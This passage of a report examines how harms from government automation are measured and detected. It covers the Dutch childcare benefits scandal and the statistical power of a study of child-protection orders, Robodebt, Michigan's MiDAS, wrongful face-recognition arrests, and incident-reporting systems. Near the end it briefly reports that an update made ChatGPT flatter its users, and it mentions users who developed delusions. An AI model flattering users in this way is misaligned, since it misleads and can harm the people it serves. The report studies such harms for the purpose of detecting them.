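With 4,100 families in each group and a rate of 4%, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2 percentage points, or about 300 families among 25,000 victims. If the scandal had led to child-protection orders in 200 extra families, a comparison of this size would probably not have found a statistically significant effect.

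CBS's main test was less sensitive still, because it also used the rates from before the harm, which have their own sampling error. Its published standard error is 0.6 percentage points, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 1.7 points, or 420 families. That is somewhat pessimistic, since the calculation treats the before and after figures as if they came from different families. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher, or from about 270 fewer families with an order to about 320 more among 25,000 victims.

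If the matching is sound, the upper end of that interval means that the scandal can account for at most about a third of the orders among victims. But the data are compatible with a figure of 320 families, which is large for a harm of this kind.

CBS explored matching several families to each victim, which could have added some precision. But with only 4,100 victims, even an unlimited supply of perfect matches would have lowered the minimum detectable effect only from 1.2 points to about 0.9. If the recovery agency had assessed all 25,000 victims in time and CBS had matched every one, the minimum detectable effect would still have been about 0.5 points, or 120 families. Researchers running a trial can enrol more people to increase its power, but CBS could not have added victims beyond those 25,000.

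The scandal may also have harmed mainly a small group of families. Suppose it raised the risk of an order from 4% to 12% for the 5% of families with the largest debts, and made no difference to the rest. The average risk would rise by only 0.4 points, although 100 of the 25,000 families would have an order because of the scandal. CBS recognised that a demand for €50,000 might have different consequences from one for €1,500, but could not test this because it lacked data on the amounts. It compared families by income, origin and single parenthood, and found no significant differences in effect. The standard errors of those comparisons are about 1.1 points, so it would usually have detected only differences larger than about 3 points.

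### Flaws that could hide an effect

Some of the matched families may have been victims too. CBS removed everyone the recovery agency had registered by July 2022, but parents were still coming forward. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2022), a letter from the minister for legal protection to the lower house of parliament, reports that the number of children of recognised victims rose from 59,805 in April 2022 to 68,165 in October. Matching makes this worse because it selects the people who look most like victims. If one in ten of the matched families was an unrecognised victim, the estimated effect would be about a tenth too small.

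A more serious concern is that the recorded starting date may be too late, in which case the matching removes part of the harm it was supposed to measure. Suppose officials first wrongly stopped a mother's benefit in 2012, causing her to fall behind on her health insurance by 2013, but the recovery agency dated the harm to 2014. CBS would pair her with another mother who was behind on her insurance, and then find that the two fared equally badly.

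CBS also identified an error in the other direction. A family may not suffer until the letter arrives or the authority starts to collect, which can be well after the recorded date. CBS therefore left the year of harm out of its main test. An order made after a family's debts had built up slowly could still fall outside the three-year window.

In 2022 CBS called the date the best available indication, but in January 2025 it wrote that no data exist from which to derive a reliable starting date for the victims. The letter is included in Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the annexes to an official inquiry's report. The later request concerned victims in general, not just those with a full assessment, which may explain some of the change. Even so, the letter weakens confidence in a study that depends on separating "before" from "after".

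The matched families may have suffered similarly from other government debts. If so, the comparison shows that the scandal harmed its victims no more than those debts harmed other poor families, which is much less reassuring than finding no harm.

### How "no evidence" became "no effect"

The text of the CBS report stated that CBS had found no evidence of extra orders on average, but that the scandal might still have caused individual families enough trouble for a court to impose one. A heading in the summary stated, without these qualifications, that being a victim does not increase the chance of child-protection measures.

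Others repeated the stronger version. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that had commissioned the study, told the minister in its letter *Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2022) that the analyses showed the scandal had not raised the chance of an order. Four weeks later the minister told parliament the same.

On 30 January 2023 CBS corrected three headings, one in the report and two in its news release. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* lists the changes. The report's heading now reads, in translation, "No evidence found that victimisation led on average to more child-protection measures". The inspectorate adopted the new wording for its own letter.

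Three days earlier, on 27 January, a newspaper had made the opposite mistake by reporting in a headline that CBS was withdrawing its disputed conclusion about children taken from their homes. CBS changed only the headings, and the study had not measured removals separately. A later Tweede Kamer paper cites the headline in a footnote.

In March 2023 the minister, Franc Weerwind, called the heading unfortunate but maintained that the content and conclusions stood. According to Omtzigt and Weerwind, CBS had by then published a separate note on its margins of uncertainty, and the minister said that the conclusion held when these were taken into account. He was right in the limited sense that an interval from 270 fewer families to 320 more provides no evidence of an increase, but the same interval also provides little evidence against an increase of 200.

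CBS has a good defence against the charge that it misled people. It consulted outside statisticians, listed the study's limitations in the summary, published its standard errors and corrected the headings. But the report did not translate the margin of error into a number of families. If it had said that the study could easily have missed 200 affected families, a minister would have found it much harder to summarise the result as "no effect".

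### Children taken from their homes

The public was most concerned about removals, in which authorities place a child with foster parents or in an institution. Removals are rarer than child-protection orders, since many children under supervision stay at home. Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asked for an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval, of how many children had been removed because of the scandal. Weerwind replied that he could not give one because the group was too small for statistically reliable results.

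A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that about 60 of the matched families (1.5%) had a child removed within three years. CBS would usually have detected an effect only if about 95 or more of the victims' families had a child removed. But reporting a wide interval, as Omtzigt had asked, would have made clear that the lack of a reliable estimate did not rule out harm.

Simple counts of removals were available, but they kept changing. In October 2021 CBS estimated that 1,115 children of victims had been removed between 2015 and 2019. By November 2022 the figure was 2,090, for a period ending in mid-2022. A special law then allowed the justice ministry to link the tax authority's list of victims to records from the courts and the child protection board. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen reprints the February 2024 result of 3,103 children and 1,878 parents.

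The count nearly tripled because more parents had registered as victims and because each exercise covered different years and sources. None of the figures shows how many removals the scandal caused, because the ministry had no equivalent list of families who were not victims and so could not work out how many removals to expect without the scandal. But the linkage identified the families, and the ministry wrote to the parents with information about support. CBS's comparison could not have identified them, even with a perfect estimate, because it produces only a rate.

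### Twenty families

For *Het kind van de rekening*, the inspectorate also reconstructed what had happened in twenty victims' families, from the first demand for repayment to the child-protection order. Its inspectors read the files and interviewed parents, some of the young people and the professionals involved.

In 17 of the 20 families, the consequences of the scandal played a small to large part in the events that led to the order. The effect was usually indirect. The debt pushed a family into poverty, and the strain worsened existing problems or created new ones. Voluntary help then failed, sometimes because the parents no longer trusted the government, and a court intervened. At least 14 families were already vulnerable, for example because of a difficult divorce or mental illness. Money was never the only reason for an order, and the inspectors found no sign that the fraud label itself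 had counted against parents. Child-protection staff often did not know how large the debts were.

This is compatible with the statistical result, although it seems to contradict it. About 164 of the 4,100 families in the CBS study had an order within three years. If a quarter of those orders would not have happened without the scandal, it caused 41 orders, an increase of one percentage point. An effect of that size is inside CBS's confidence interval, and CBS's main test would have missed it more than half the time. If the share was half, the effect would have been two points, which CBS's result makes unlikely. The finding that the scandal "played a part" in 17 of 20 cases does not show which share is closer to the truth.

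The inspectors did not establish that the scandal directly caused the order in any family. They could not observe how the same family would have fared without the debt, and they examined only families that ended up with an order. Comparing these with equally indebted families who coped would have been useful. The case studies offer a plausible mechanism, with details that evaluators could look for in other data, such as the size of the debt and the point at which voluntary help broke down. The summary again states that the earlier comparison had shown no increase in the average chance of an order, even though the inspectorate had dropped that wording months before.

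The courts also examined their own files but could not establish from them the order in which the families' problems had arisen, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie (2025). A judge's file on a child typically begins when the family is already in crisis, so a debt from three years earlier may appear only as background, if at all.

### The Hamer committee

The government set up an independent committee under Mariëtte Hamer to investigate the removals. The committee asked CBS for data on the characteristics of victims' families, both those with a removal and those without. CBS refused on the advice of its internal ethics committee, mainly because it could not construct a suitable comparison group. It argued that victims were often in the public eye and deserved figures with proper context, without which readers could not tell whether a number was unusual for families in a similar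 position.

The earlier fourfold gap shows why CBS was worried. But the refusal, made because no good causal estimate was possible, also left the inquiry without descriptive figures on the most severe harm. Figures on the 1,878 parents, clearly labelled as descriptive, could have shown how many had large debts or had asked for help before the removal.

The committee's report, *Erfenis van onrecht* (March 2025), drew on interviews with parents and children and an analysis of case files. In a debate that July, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Kritiek op het onderzoek van de jeugdbescherming naar de eigen rol*, one member of parliament said the committee had found that a large share of the removals could have been prevented. Another added that these removals would not have happened without the scandal.

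The two claims differ because a removal can be preventable without the scandal having caused it. Better support might have kept a child at home even if the family's troubles had begun long before the tax authority's letter. CBS's result concerns only causation, and for removals it is too imprecise to contradict either claim. Without waiting for a firmer estimate, the cabinet accepted in its response (Kabinet, 2025) that the removed children should receive recognition and specific support.

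### Why the victims had to be found first

In Indiana, researchers knew which counties had the automated system from the day it started. The Dutch researchers needed to know which parents the state had wronged, but the tax authority's records did not distinguish wrongful reclaims from justified ones. CBS could run its comparison only after the scandal had become public, parents had come forward, and the recovery agency had gone through some 7,500 files, by which time the practices were up to 18 years old.

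A trial of the fraud checks on all recipients at the time would have had little chance of detecting the effect on children. Suppose it had randomly exposed half of 1.26 million recipients to the checks, and officials had wrongly pursued 2% of that half, roughly the ratio of known victims to recipients in the CBS study. Suppose also that this had raised those families' risk of a child-protection order by 1.3 percentage points, the upper limit of CBS's interval. The rate for the whole exposed group would have risen by 0.026 points. With a normal rate of about 1%, a trial of that size would usually detect only a rise of 0.05 points or more.

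The same trial would have measured very precisely how much money officials reclaimed. But it would have counted the sums taken from innocent parents as savings unless somebody had reopened the files.

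## How past failures of government automation were discovered

The Australian government counted money taken from innocent people as savings. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it said it had overpaid. Moynihan reports in *Robodebt* that the government judged the scheme by gross savings, not by accuracy.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

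Robodebt applied a fixed rule, without machine learning. A computer took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the job, and compared the result with what the benefit recipient had reported for each fortnight. If the recipient could not explain the difference, the Department of Human Services demanded repayment.

Suppose a shop employs a woman for a full year and pays her A$13,000, all of it for shifts in the first six months. She claims a benefit for the other six and truthfully reports earning nothing. The rule assigns her A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while claiming.

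Officials had averaged incomes this way before, but only after trying every other means of finding the real figures. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, described what changed in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The department stopped asking employers for pay records and left recipients to find them, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier. This allowed it to plan 783,000 cases a year instead of about 20,000.

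According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some did owe money, but often much less than the department claimed. In two cases that Glenn investigated, a woman's payslips reduced her debt from A$2,203 to A$332, and a security guard's debt fell from A$3,777 to zero.

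### What the department measured

The department ran a two-stage pilot in 2015. According to Glenn, about 70% of the cases ended in a debt, the average debt was A$2,546, and 40% of recipients got in touch after the first letter. These figures cannot separate real debts from false ones, because a debt that arose when someone had moved house and never saw the letter would have counted towards the 70%. When Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, it said it had not.

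Nobody seems to have done an impact evaluation when the scheme expanded, and Glenn recommended a comprehensive one before the department extended the scheme further. He compared the scheme with the older manual process. About 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to have no debt under both. Glenn found this reassuring, and said critics were wrong to call the 20% an error rate.

The comparison was less reassuring than it looked because the 20% included only people who had managed to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who never received the letter was counted as a debtor. The manual process had also selected the 20,000 most suspicious of roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, so the share of people without a debt should have risen as the department moved on to less suspicious cases. It may have stayed the same because people who owed nothing were being counted as debtors.

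The number of complaints was also misleading, because the department did not record requests for reassessment as complaints, even when they led it to correct a debt. By the end of February 2017, it had received complaints about fewer than 1% of its letters. The Parliament of Australia published the ombudsman's own count of 331 complaints in the five months to March 2017, or about one for every 380 people who had received a Robodebt notice in 2016.

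### Who raised the alarm in Australia

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services were the first to see the problem. In late 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to findings from a Royal Commission (a public inquiry that reported in 2023) quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Moynihan adds that compliance officers warned their managers in early 2016, and that a national welfare body asked the government to suspend the scheme that December.

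In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that the averaging was unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. Carney did not need a large sample, because the computer applied the same rule to everyone and a legal fault in one averaged debt would therefore affect them all.

The ruling did not stop the scheme. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never reading a 2017 tribunal finding that such debts were unenforceable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that departments alert senior officials to them.

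Most of the harm came after these warnings. The government began about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). This means 81% began after the point when the inquiry believed the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month recipients filed a class action.

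False debts were common, but they also led to rarer and more severe harm. Beach writes that many documented deaths were connected to a Robodebt demand. The settlement he approved, worth up to A$548.5 million, covers people close to those who died who became mentally ill as a result. Each claimant must show that the demand materially contributed to the death. An evaluation of ordinary size could not have measured an increase in deaths, but a simple count of false debts would have given warning of the danger.

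### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system followed programmed rules, and until August 2015 it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without a human decision. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in this period. The state later re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of those it re-examined were wrong.

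Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* estimates that MiDAS falsely accused at least 20,000 people. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number at more than 34,000, and the University of Michigan (2024) puts it at about 40,000. Government Technology also describes records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under Michigan's freedom of information law. The records suggest that, because of a fault in importing data, MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed.

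Claimants and their lawyers had noticed the false accusations long before the state reviewed them. Michigan Public (2015) interviewed Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a nonprofit for unemployed workers, in August 2015, when officials were still praising MiDAS for saving money and rooting out fraud. Claimants filed a class action the same year (Associated Press, 2017). Bridge Michigan credits Gray with exposing the scandal, and the state's next governor put him in charge of the agency in 2019.

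The agency already had a warning in its own appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. The state auditor later found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). Appeals can exaggerate the error rate if the people with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. They can also miss errors when people don't know they have been accused, and many of these claimants never received notice. But an agency that loses 92% of its appeals has good reason to reopen a sample of its other cases. The state's later review suggests that the error rate in those cases was similar.

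No impact evaluation of MiDAS seems to have been published. The claimants settled for $20 million, which the University of Michigan says they waited nearly nine years to receive.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Police face recognition, which uses machine learning, has led to few known wrongful arrests. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, and the software ranks the photographs in a database by how closely they resemble it. A large database is likely to contain some strangers who look like the suspect. If the software wrongly matched one face in a million, a search of ten million driving licence photographs would produce about ten false candidates, even if the culprit was not in the database. The harm occurs when officers treat a candidate as the culprit without checking.

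In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search linked blurry footage of a theft to his licence photograph. *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the case was unusual only because the public found out about it. At least a quarter of the country's 18,000 police agencies had access to facial recognition software.

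Reporters and campaigners have since published different counts of the known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. The Washington Post found at least eight, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026, including the arrest of a man who spent 17 months in jail. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes a further arrest as the fifteenth.

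In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint. She spent about six months in jail because of a face recognition error and has sued the city of Fargo and a detective, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

In the other case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed his lawsuit to continue, ruling that the police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match. Vizcay Osorio alleges that the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

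Both victims knew enough to sue, but others may not know they have a case. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, some defendants never learned that face recognition had contributed to their arrest. The police may also dispute the cause. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that New York's police force denied making false arrests based on matches, while public defenders said they knew of a man it had held for a month.

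### Why wrongful arrests are hard to measure

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not show how often facial recognition searches lead to them unless police also published the number of searches. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports three wrongful arrests in Detroit. It also reports that searches have fallen by 91% since 2023 and that stricter rules followed a legal settlement in 2024.

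If the three wrongful arrests came from 1,000 searches, the rate would be three per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.7. If the police then made only 90 searches under the new rules, they would have a 76% chance of making no wrongful arrests even if the rules had made no difference. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the rules work.

A trial would need many more cases than that. If face recognition caused three wrongful arrests per 1,000 cases and the police otherwise never arrested the wrong person, researchers would need about 2,600 cases per group to attribute the arrests to the software. They would need more in practice because the police also arrest innocent people whom witnesses have misidentified. But unlike a list of victims, a trial could also show whether the software prevents some of those mistakes.

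No impact evaluation appears to have counted wrongful arrests. Counting them accurately would be hard even with enough cases, because someone would have to establish which of the arrested people were innocent. A dropped charge is an imperfect proxy, since prosecutors also drop charges against guilty people when the evidence is thin.

### The cases compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Face recognition arrests |
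|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Australian Department of Human Services | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | US police forces |
| Technology | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Machine learning, with officers deciding whom to arrest |
| Error | Treated irregular income as steady income | Made fraud findings from incomplete data | Officers relied on a false match |
| People known to be harmed | About 433,000 | 20,000 to 40,000 | About 15 |
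| First known harm | July 2015 | October 2013 | January 2020 or earlier |
| Official acknowledgement | November 2019, when the government stopped relying solely on averaging | February 2016 (state audit) and December 2016 (state review) | Case by case |
| Delay | 4 years 4 months | 2 years 4 months to the audit | Varies |
| Who brought it to light | Staff, recipients, welfare groups and a tribunal member | Claimants and their lawyers, then the auditor and journalists | Arrested people and their lawyers, civil liberties groups and journalists |
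| Impact evaluation | None known; a pilot measured debts and responses | None known | None known that counted wrongful arrests |

The governments had enough cases to detect the first two failures. Before the full launch of Robodebt, the department released 1,000 cases into the automated system. If 70% of them ended in a debt, as in the pilot, the department had about 700 debts to check. If one in ten of those debts was too high, officials who checked 100 at random against pay records would have found ten errors on average, and almost certainly at least one. In Michigan, if the 93% error rate was typical, reopening ten randomly chosen fraud findings would probably have revealed at least nine mistakes.

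Officials would not have needed a control group for these checks, because a payslip shows whether a particular debt is correct. A trial could have added a comparison with the manual process, which also made mistakes. But if evaluators had measured only savings, or the share of cases that ended in a debt, a larger trial would have estimated those outcomes more precisely without showing whether the debts were correct. Glenn came close to the right solution in April 2017, when he suggested that the department test a "sizeable sample" of debts, including those of people who had never responded.

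In both cases, people noticed the harm well before the government acknowledged it. It is hard to know whether better measurement would have shortened the delay. The Australian government had already disregarded legal advice, its own staff and numerous tribunal decisions, so it might have disregarded an evaluation too. Beach notes the Royal Commission's finding that deception involving the Department of Social Services lay behind the ombudsman's report. Still, a published estimate that one debt in ten was false would have been much harder to explain away than a few hundred complaints. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions. That body, rather than the department, would then choose what to measure.

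### Failures missing from the list

We can learn little from these cases about how often impact evaluations detect harm, because only failures that somebody discovered can appear in the table. A good evaluation may also prevent a failure from becoming famous. Suppose governments design twenty harmful systems, pilots lead them to abandon fifteen, and the other five become scandals. A list of scandals would include none of the successful pilots, even though they stopped three-quarters of the harmful systems. The Texas welfare project that Wu and Meyer mention is only a partial exception, since it did a lot of harm before the state cancelled it.

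The list also over-represents harms that victims can prove. Robodebt recipients could produce payslips, and Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank. Even these kinds of harm could be hard to prove. The security guard whose debt fell to zero had worked for a company that no longer existed, and he told Glenn that officials would not accept his bank statements. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials had to read thousands of files to establish when the harm to each family began. A parent whose child is removed because of a misleading risk score may have no such evidence, since nobody can show what would have happened if the child had stayed at home.

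## Incident reports from staff, users and the public

During Robodebt, officials corrected false debts without recording that anybody had complained. The corrections helped the people affected but left managers with no record of how often the scheme went wrong. Passive surveillance can preserve that information if staff describe the reports they receive in standard terms and look for patterns in them, as drug regulators have done for decades.

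### From a doctor's report to a signal

In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects of vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that two federal health agencies run it jointly. California's governor requested their study of how to regulate the most capable AI models.

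Suppose a 17-year-old boy goes to hospital with chest pain three days after a vaccination. His doctor fills in a form with the vaccine, the dates, his age and what happened, and doesn't have to show that the vaccine was the cause. Staff translate the description into standard medical terms, so that "inflamed heart muscle" and "myocarditis" are counted together. They check for duplicates, since the boy's parents may have sent a report too, and ask for his medical records if the case is serious. Analysts then compare how often each kind of event appears in reports about each vaccine, and doctors review anything unusual. If the pattern still looks worrying, researchers test it with data on how many people had the vaccine and how many fell ill.

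Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination shows that such reports are useful, but that analysts can easily miss something in them. Doctors first noticed the problem in individual patients, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). A later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts would have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start. That is plausible, although doing so for every vaccine and side effect would also produce many more false leads.

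### Finding a pattern in complaints

A department could analyse complaints in the same way. Suppose the welfare department uses its fraud tool on some claims and not on others, and receives 8,000 complaints in a year. Nobody expected the tool to confuse people with similar names, but staff sort complaints by subject, and one subject is mistaken identity.

| | Mistaken identity | Other complaints | Total |
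|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handled with the tool | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Claims handled without it | 9 | 5,991 | 6,000 |

Mistaken identity accounts for 0.6% of the complaints in the first row and 0.15% of those in the second. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (12 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (9 ÷ 6,000) = 4

A common convention in drug safety counts a ratio as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports and has a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts are from what equal shares would produce. With equal shares, about five of the 21 complaints about mistaken identity would concern the tool. The actual number is 12 and the statistic is about 10, so the complaints pass the test easily.

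This justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the tool caused any harm, because the ratio compares shares of complaints, not rates of harm. Suppose the department handled a million claims. If it used the tool on a quarter of them, complaints about mistaken identity were four times as frequent with the tool, at 48 per million claims against 12 without it. If it used the tool on 571,000 of them, the rate was 21 per million in both groups. The ratio would still be 4 in the second case, because people whose claims went through the tool complained less about everything else, such as delays.

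The department can check this, since it knows how many claims it handled each way. It should also read the 21 files. If investigators find that in several of them the tool merged the records of two people with the same name and birthday, they will have found the cause without more statistics.

The ratio can also hide a harm. Suppose the tool broke down for a week, and 6,000 more people complained that their claims were late. Mistaken identity would fall to 0.15% of the complaints about the tool, and the ratio would fall to 1, although the same 12 people had been harmed.

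### What complaints can reveal that trials miss

Complaints from a whole caseload can reveal more about rare harms than a careful study of a small part of it, even if most victims never complain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Suppose an AI tool ruins one family in 10,000 and the same share of victims complain. Among a million claims, there would be 100 ruined families and about five complaints, with an 86% chance of at least three. A trial that used the tool on 10,000 claims would include one ruined family on average.

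Incident reporting also doesn't require anyone to list the possible harms beforehand. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the main benefits of such a system, which they see as a complement to randomised trials. In the example above, a trial designed to measure savings and successful appeals would probably not have counted cases of mistaken identity, but a claimant who received somebody else's debt would have described the mistake in a report.

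A complaints line also stays open after a trial has ended. If a faulty update ruined 2,000 families, about 96 would complain, probably within a few weeks of one another. Similarly, Dai and colleagues credit users' social media posts with alerting OpenAI when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

But social media is an unreliable substitute for a reporting system. Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed severe delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not respond as decisively. The delusions were harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also did less because each story remained a separate anecdote. Posts about a fault in a benefits tool that affects a few hundred people with irregular wages are unlikely to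 spread widely.

Passive surveillance works best when the harm is unusual and follows soon after its cause. A doctor will wonder what caused an inflamed heart in a healthy boy of 17, but not a heart attack in a man of 85. Similarly, if a poor family is evicted eight months after a payment stopped, they and everyone who tries to help them may blame the landlord, and the eviction may never lead to a report about the tool.

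### People who never report

Mengesha and colleagues list six things that must happen before a harm appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as a failure of AI, and a record of it must survive. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases dropped out at each step, only one harm in 64 would be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues also expect databases to include dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims, and to omit slow and diffuse harms to people with few resources, who are often the people a welfare department deals with.

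People dealing with a government may find it especially hard to recognise the role of AI. A letter that stops a benefit may carry an official's name and not mention an AI tool. Other people may know that a tool has harmed them but not that they can report it. Dai and colleagues consider this lack of awareness a serious weakness of any such reporting scheme.

A department can solve part of this problem by recording which systems, and which version of each, handled every claim, and attaching that record to any complaint about it. Complainants then only have to say what went wrong, not whether AI was involved. This would also have let the department in the example fill in both rows of its table.

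Most victims do not complain, so an absence of complaints is very weak evidence of safety. If 4.8% of victims complain, the chance that n victims all stay silent is 0.952ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 61. A year without complaints is therefore compatible with serious harm to 60 families.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose 40 falsely accused people complained to the department, 30 went to an advice charity, and six did both. The charity saw six of the department's 40 complainants, or 15%. If it saw the same share of all victims, there are 30 ÷ 0.15, or 200, victims in total, although only 64 appear on either list. This estimate is too low if, as seems probable, people who complain to one body are more likely to approach the other. People who don't know they have been accused will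 appear on neither list, so the true number could be much higher.

### Public databases of AI incidents

AI in government has no equivalent of VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. The best-known public records of AI incidents draw largely on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) says that aviation safety inspired the AI Incident Database, which a researcher started so that developers could learn from past failures. Pilots and airlines report to aviation schemes directly, but the AI Incident Database depends mostly on volunteers who submit news articles for its editors to review.

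By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues count 123 named contributors; the number of anonymous ones is unknown. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents recorded by May 2024. The most common sources were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post, so a harm that no large English-language outlet covers may never reach such a database.

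The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated the process. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a language model to classify groups of news articles about AI as describing an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. It groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may count as a new event. The monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards at the end of September 2026, up from about 14,783 in May.

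A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also covers algorithms and automation, so it includes rule-based systems like Robodebt. It held 1,009 incidents in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The collections are difficult to combine because this repository and the AI Incident Database have only six fields in common, according to Agarwal and Nene. To address this problem, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, which lists the details to record about each incident so that reports from different countries can be compared. Better forms would make existing reports more useful, but would not capture harms that victims don't report.

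Some governments, including those of the UK and the Netherlands, also publish registers of the algorithms they use. These registers list the systems but not the harms they cause. Public registers of harms from government AI are much harder to find.

### How many recorded incidents concern governments

Researchers from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, have classified some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. In an early round, described in the database's *CSETv0*, they marked 12 out of 100 as public-sector deployments, a category that includes public transport. In a later round they labelled incidents by sector, and the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 16 labels for law enforcement, 13 for public administration and two for defence, out of 268. That is also about 12%, but one incident can have several labels, and some of the health and education labels may concern public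 services too.

If 12% of all 1,460 incidents involved governments, there would be about 175 such incidents. The true number could well be lower, because much of the record now consists of people using AI to deceive others. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents, reports that about half were intentional and that the most common purpose of the AI system was to make deepfake videos.

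Even an exact count would not show how many people governments had harmed because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, some entries describe a single victim and others describe hundreds. The OECD's label for government, security and defence does not isolate harms caused by governments either. In September 2026 it covered a combat drone that beat human pilots in simulations. It also covered a case in Singapore in which a man, not the government, used AI to fake a photograph of a crocodile in a reservoir, and the authorities searched for the animal.

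Some government failures reach the AI Incident Database without a complaint from anyone harmed. A December 2025 entry in its *General public of the United Kingdom* records that police face recognition produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The UK government found this in its own tests, and the Home Office disclosed it. Another entry, in the database's *Government agencies*, concerns a South African white paper on citizenship and immigration with a list of apparently invented references. The department withdrew the list and suspended two officials. The incident embarrassed the department, which said the policy was unaffected, but it was not the kind of rare harm that ruins a family. The database records both kinds of event, and a simple count gives them equal weight.

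### More reports or more harm

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of claims a tool processes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that incident databases cannot measure risk unless researchers also know how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents.

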